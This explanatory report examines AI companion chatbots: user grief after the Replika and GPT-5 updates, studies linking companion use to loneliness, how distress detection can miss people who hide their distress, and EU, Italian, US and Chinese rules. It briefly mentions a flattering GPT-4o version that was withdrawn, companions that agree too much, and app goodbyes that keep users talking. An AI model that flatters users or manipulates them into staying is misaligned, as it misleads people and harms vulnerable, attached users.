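Even a change that makes an agent more honest can hurt people who have grown attached to it. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study by De Freitas's team of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, after Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o. (OpenAI had already withdrawn one especially flattering version of GPT-4o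 that April.)

The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this loss, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

Given their timing, the updates probably caused the change in mood on the forums. But the posts are not clinical assessments, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users. Angry users are also more likely to post than contented ones, so the change in mood among all users may have been smaller.

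The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes another study of the loss of GPT-4o. The more strongly users felt that the change had been forced on them, the more they wrote about rights and fair treatment. Their expressions of grief and attachment stayed between about 13% and 17% regardless of how coerced they felt. Giving users a choice might therefore have reduced the protests but done little to ease the grief, though the sample was small.

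Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) report in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that no platform has deliberately designed a way for users' relationships with companion chatbots to end. This matters when correcting a miscalibrated companion, because if it has agreed too much for a year, a sudden correction may feel to the user like rejection.

### Do companions help lonely people?

De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) describes interviews in which Replika users found the chatbot non-judgmental and thought it improved their well-being. It also cites evidence that some users come to put the chatbot ahead of their real relationships.

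Inc. Russia reports two experiments by Shafali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria, in which 167 and then 350 students responded to scenarios with chatbots. After scenarios with an emotionally attuned bot, students rated their psychological well-being higher but were less willing to keep up contact with people. Both effects may have the same source, since both were stronger the closer students felt to the bot. An avatar that seemed to be in the room strengthened them further. The students were stating intentions after an imagined conversation, though, and may not act on them.

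The largest of these studies of actual companion users is a Stanford study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 1,131 adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

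People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users with the same intensity of use (a coefficient of −0.48). Two other measures of companionship use, one based on people's descriptions and one on their chats, were also linked to lower well-being. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but there was no sign that this made up for the lower well-being that goes with a small social network.

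Zhang and colleagues' survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't establish that chatbots lower well-being. They point out that people with lower well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, and PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) repeats the causal claim.

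An invented example shows how much this could explain. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on anyone, and that 300 of 1,000 users have a well-being score of 3 while the other 700 have a score of 5. If 20% of the lower-scoring group and 8% of the higher-scoring group use chatbots for companionship, those 116 users average 3.97 and everyone else averages 4.46. The gap of 0.49 is about as large as the one in the study.

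The study's details don't settle the question either. Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, heavier use had almost no association with well-being, since the coefficients nearly cancel (0.30 for intensity and −0.31 for its interaction with companionship). Among people with other main reasons, heavier use was associated with higher well-being, which is why the gap in well-being between the two groups widened with use.

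More worryingly, among people who gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, those who disclosed more about themselves had lower well-being. This pattern was not significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions, and the causation could again run the other way, since people in trouble have more to disclose. The most personal chats were mostly about emotional distress, and 18% included suicidal thoughts. A chatbot's failure to notice distress would be most dangerous for these users, whatever brought them to it.

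To separate cause from correlation, researchers would have to give a random half of a group of lonely people access to a companion for several months. They would have to measure both loneliness and how often participants see other people, because a companion could reduce both.

### Who gets the errors

An agent's average accuracy can hide a group that it consistently fails. Suppose a support service alerts a human whenever the agent's reading of distress passes 6 out of 10. Of 1,000 people whose distress is really 8, 900 show it fully and 100 show only half of it. The agent reads the first group as 8 and the second as 4, so it catches 90% of the cases overall but none in the second group. Lowering the threshold to 3 for everyone would catch them, but also trigger alerts for people in the first group who are only mildly upset. An agent that learned how much of their distress each person shows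 would avoid both errors.

The people in the second group may not be a random selection. Expressions of the same feeling were often subtler in Japan than elsewhere, and the language models in the AttuneBench test read people with diagnoses such as depression or autism less accurately. In the experiments on warmth, the warm models' answers got worse for people who were sad. Some users are also more exposed to any mistakes a companion makes. In the Stanford survey, people with small social networks disclosed more to chatbots, and non-binary users were more likely to use them mainly for companionship.

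### What the law limits

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety uses. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly on the scientific grounds that people express emotion differently across cultures and situations, so the systems may be unreliable and may discriminate. It also cites the imbalance of power, since an employee or a pupil can't easily refuse.

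The Act's ban covers only emotion recognition from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't apply to software that judges mood from typed messages. It also allows systems that detect drowsy drivers, because the Act doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions. The ban doesn't cover a companion app that someone uses at home. A separate ban on manipulative techniques could apply there, but only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An app's goodbye that keeps someone talking for another minute probably wouldn't be harmful enough to qualify.

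Data protection law has had more effect on AI companions so far. According to Boles, Italy fined Replika's maker, Luka, 5 million euros in 2025, and the app remains banned there. In the United States, lawsuits have put pressure on companies. Character.AI began restricting users under 18 soon after a mother sued it for the wrongful death of her 14-year-old child. Psychiatric Times reports that the company limited them to two hours a day and banned open-ended chats.

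China's rules on human-like AI interaction services, in force since July 2026, deal with companions directly. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft required providers to let users leave without obstruction and to remind them to take a break after two hours. It also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. A provider can meet that last requirement only if its system reads people accurately, including those who hide their distress. The company would also learn from the same assessment which users find it hardest to leave.
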